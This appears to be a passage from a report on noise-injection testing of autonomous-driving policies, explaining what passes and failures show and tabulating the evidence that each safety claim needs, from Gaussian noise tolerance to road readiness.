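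On 2 July 2026, the regulator closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### What a pass or a fail supports

If a policy often crashes with the errors its sensors would ordinarily produce, it has a defect to fix before any harder test. A pass is less informative, because a policy can tolerate small errors in every reading and still fail when a car disappears from the readings. In Turlej's experiment, a policy that did well with independent errors failed almost four times as often with late detections and ghost objects that persisted.

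A made-up example shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose half of all policies would handle real sensor failures badly, and a noise test fails 40% of these and 2% of the others. A policy that fails the test then has a 95% chance of handling real failures badly. A policy that passes still has a 38% chance, down from 50% before the test.

The argument depends on the noise being realistic. Errors that are independent in each image can be harder than real ones for a policy that calculates speed from successive images, so the policy may fail for a reason that would not arise on the road. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, Gaussian noise reproduced most of their planner's real collisions but added many false alarms. For everyday perception errors, a scenario without a collision was therefore more reliable than one with a collision. The experiment did not include broken or blinded sensors,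 so it gives no further reason to trust a pass as evidence about those.

There is a good case for using noise tests early, even if they don't prove safety on their own. They can quickly find policies that depend on impossibly exact data, and developers can run them after every change to the software. That leaves more time for slower tests with 3D simulators, recorded sensor data and real cars.

The test is also useful for comparing policies, but only for the kind of error tested. The maze experiment shows the risk of drawing broader conclusions. In the large noise zone, the noise-trained PPO policy reached the goal more often but also crashed much more often. The choice between two policies can also change when cars disappear instead of moving slightly, so a tester should repeat at least the final comparison with injected failures.

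### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The policy tolerates independent Gaussian noise at a given σ | Closed-loop episodes with and without noise, σ in physical units, and confidence intervals for the collision rates |
| One policy tolerates this noise better than another | The same traffic seeds and noise levels for both, with collisions, speed and distance covered reported separately |
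| A training method produces policies that tolerate noise | The same comparison over many training seeds, including results without noise |
| The policy tolerates a particular sensor's everyday errors | Closed-loop tests with errors measured on that sensor and its detection software, including bias, correlation and missed objects |
| No error within a stated limit can cause a crash | A proof for whole drives that covers every error within the limit; a search that finds no crash is not enough |
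| The car stays safe when one sensor fails | Injected blockage, delay, miscalibration and power loss, each with several durations and starting times, using the car's real fault-handling software |
| The car stays safe when one cause affects several sensors | Simultaneous failures of all the sensors that the cause can reach, with no sensor kept intact by design |
| The car drives safely in fog, rain or glare | Sensor data recorded in those conditions, closed-loop simulation checked against the recordings, and track tests with the complete car |
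| Results from the simulator carry over to a real car | Matching tests on the actual vehicle with its own sensors, with enough trials to compare failure rates |
| The car is safe enough for public roads | A full safety argument covering both faults and performance limits, backed by road data that include the distance driven in each condition |
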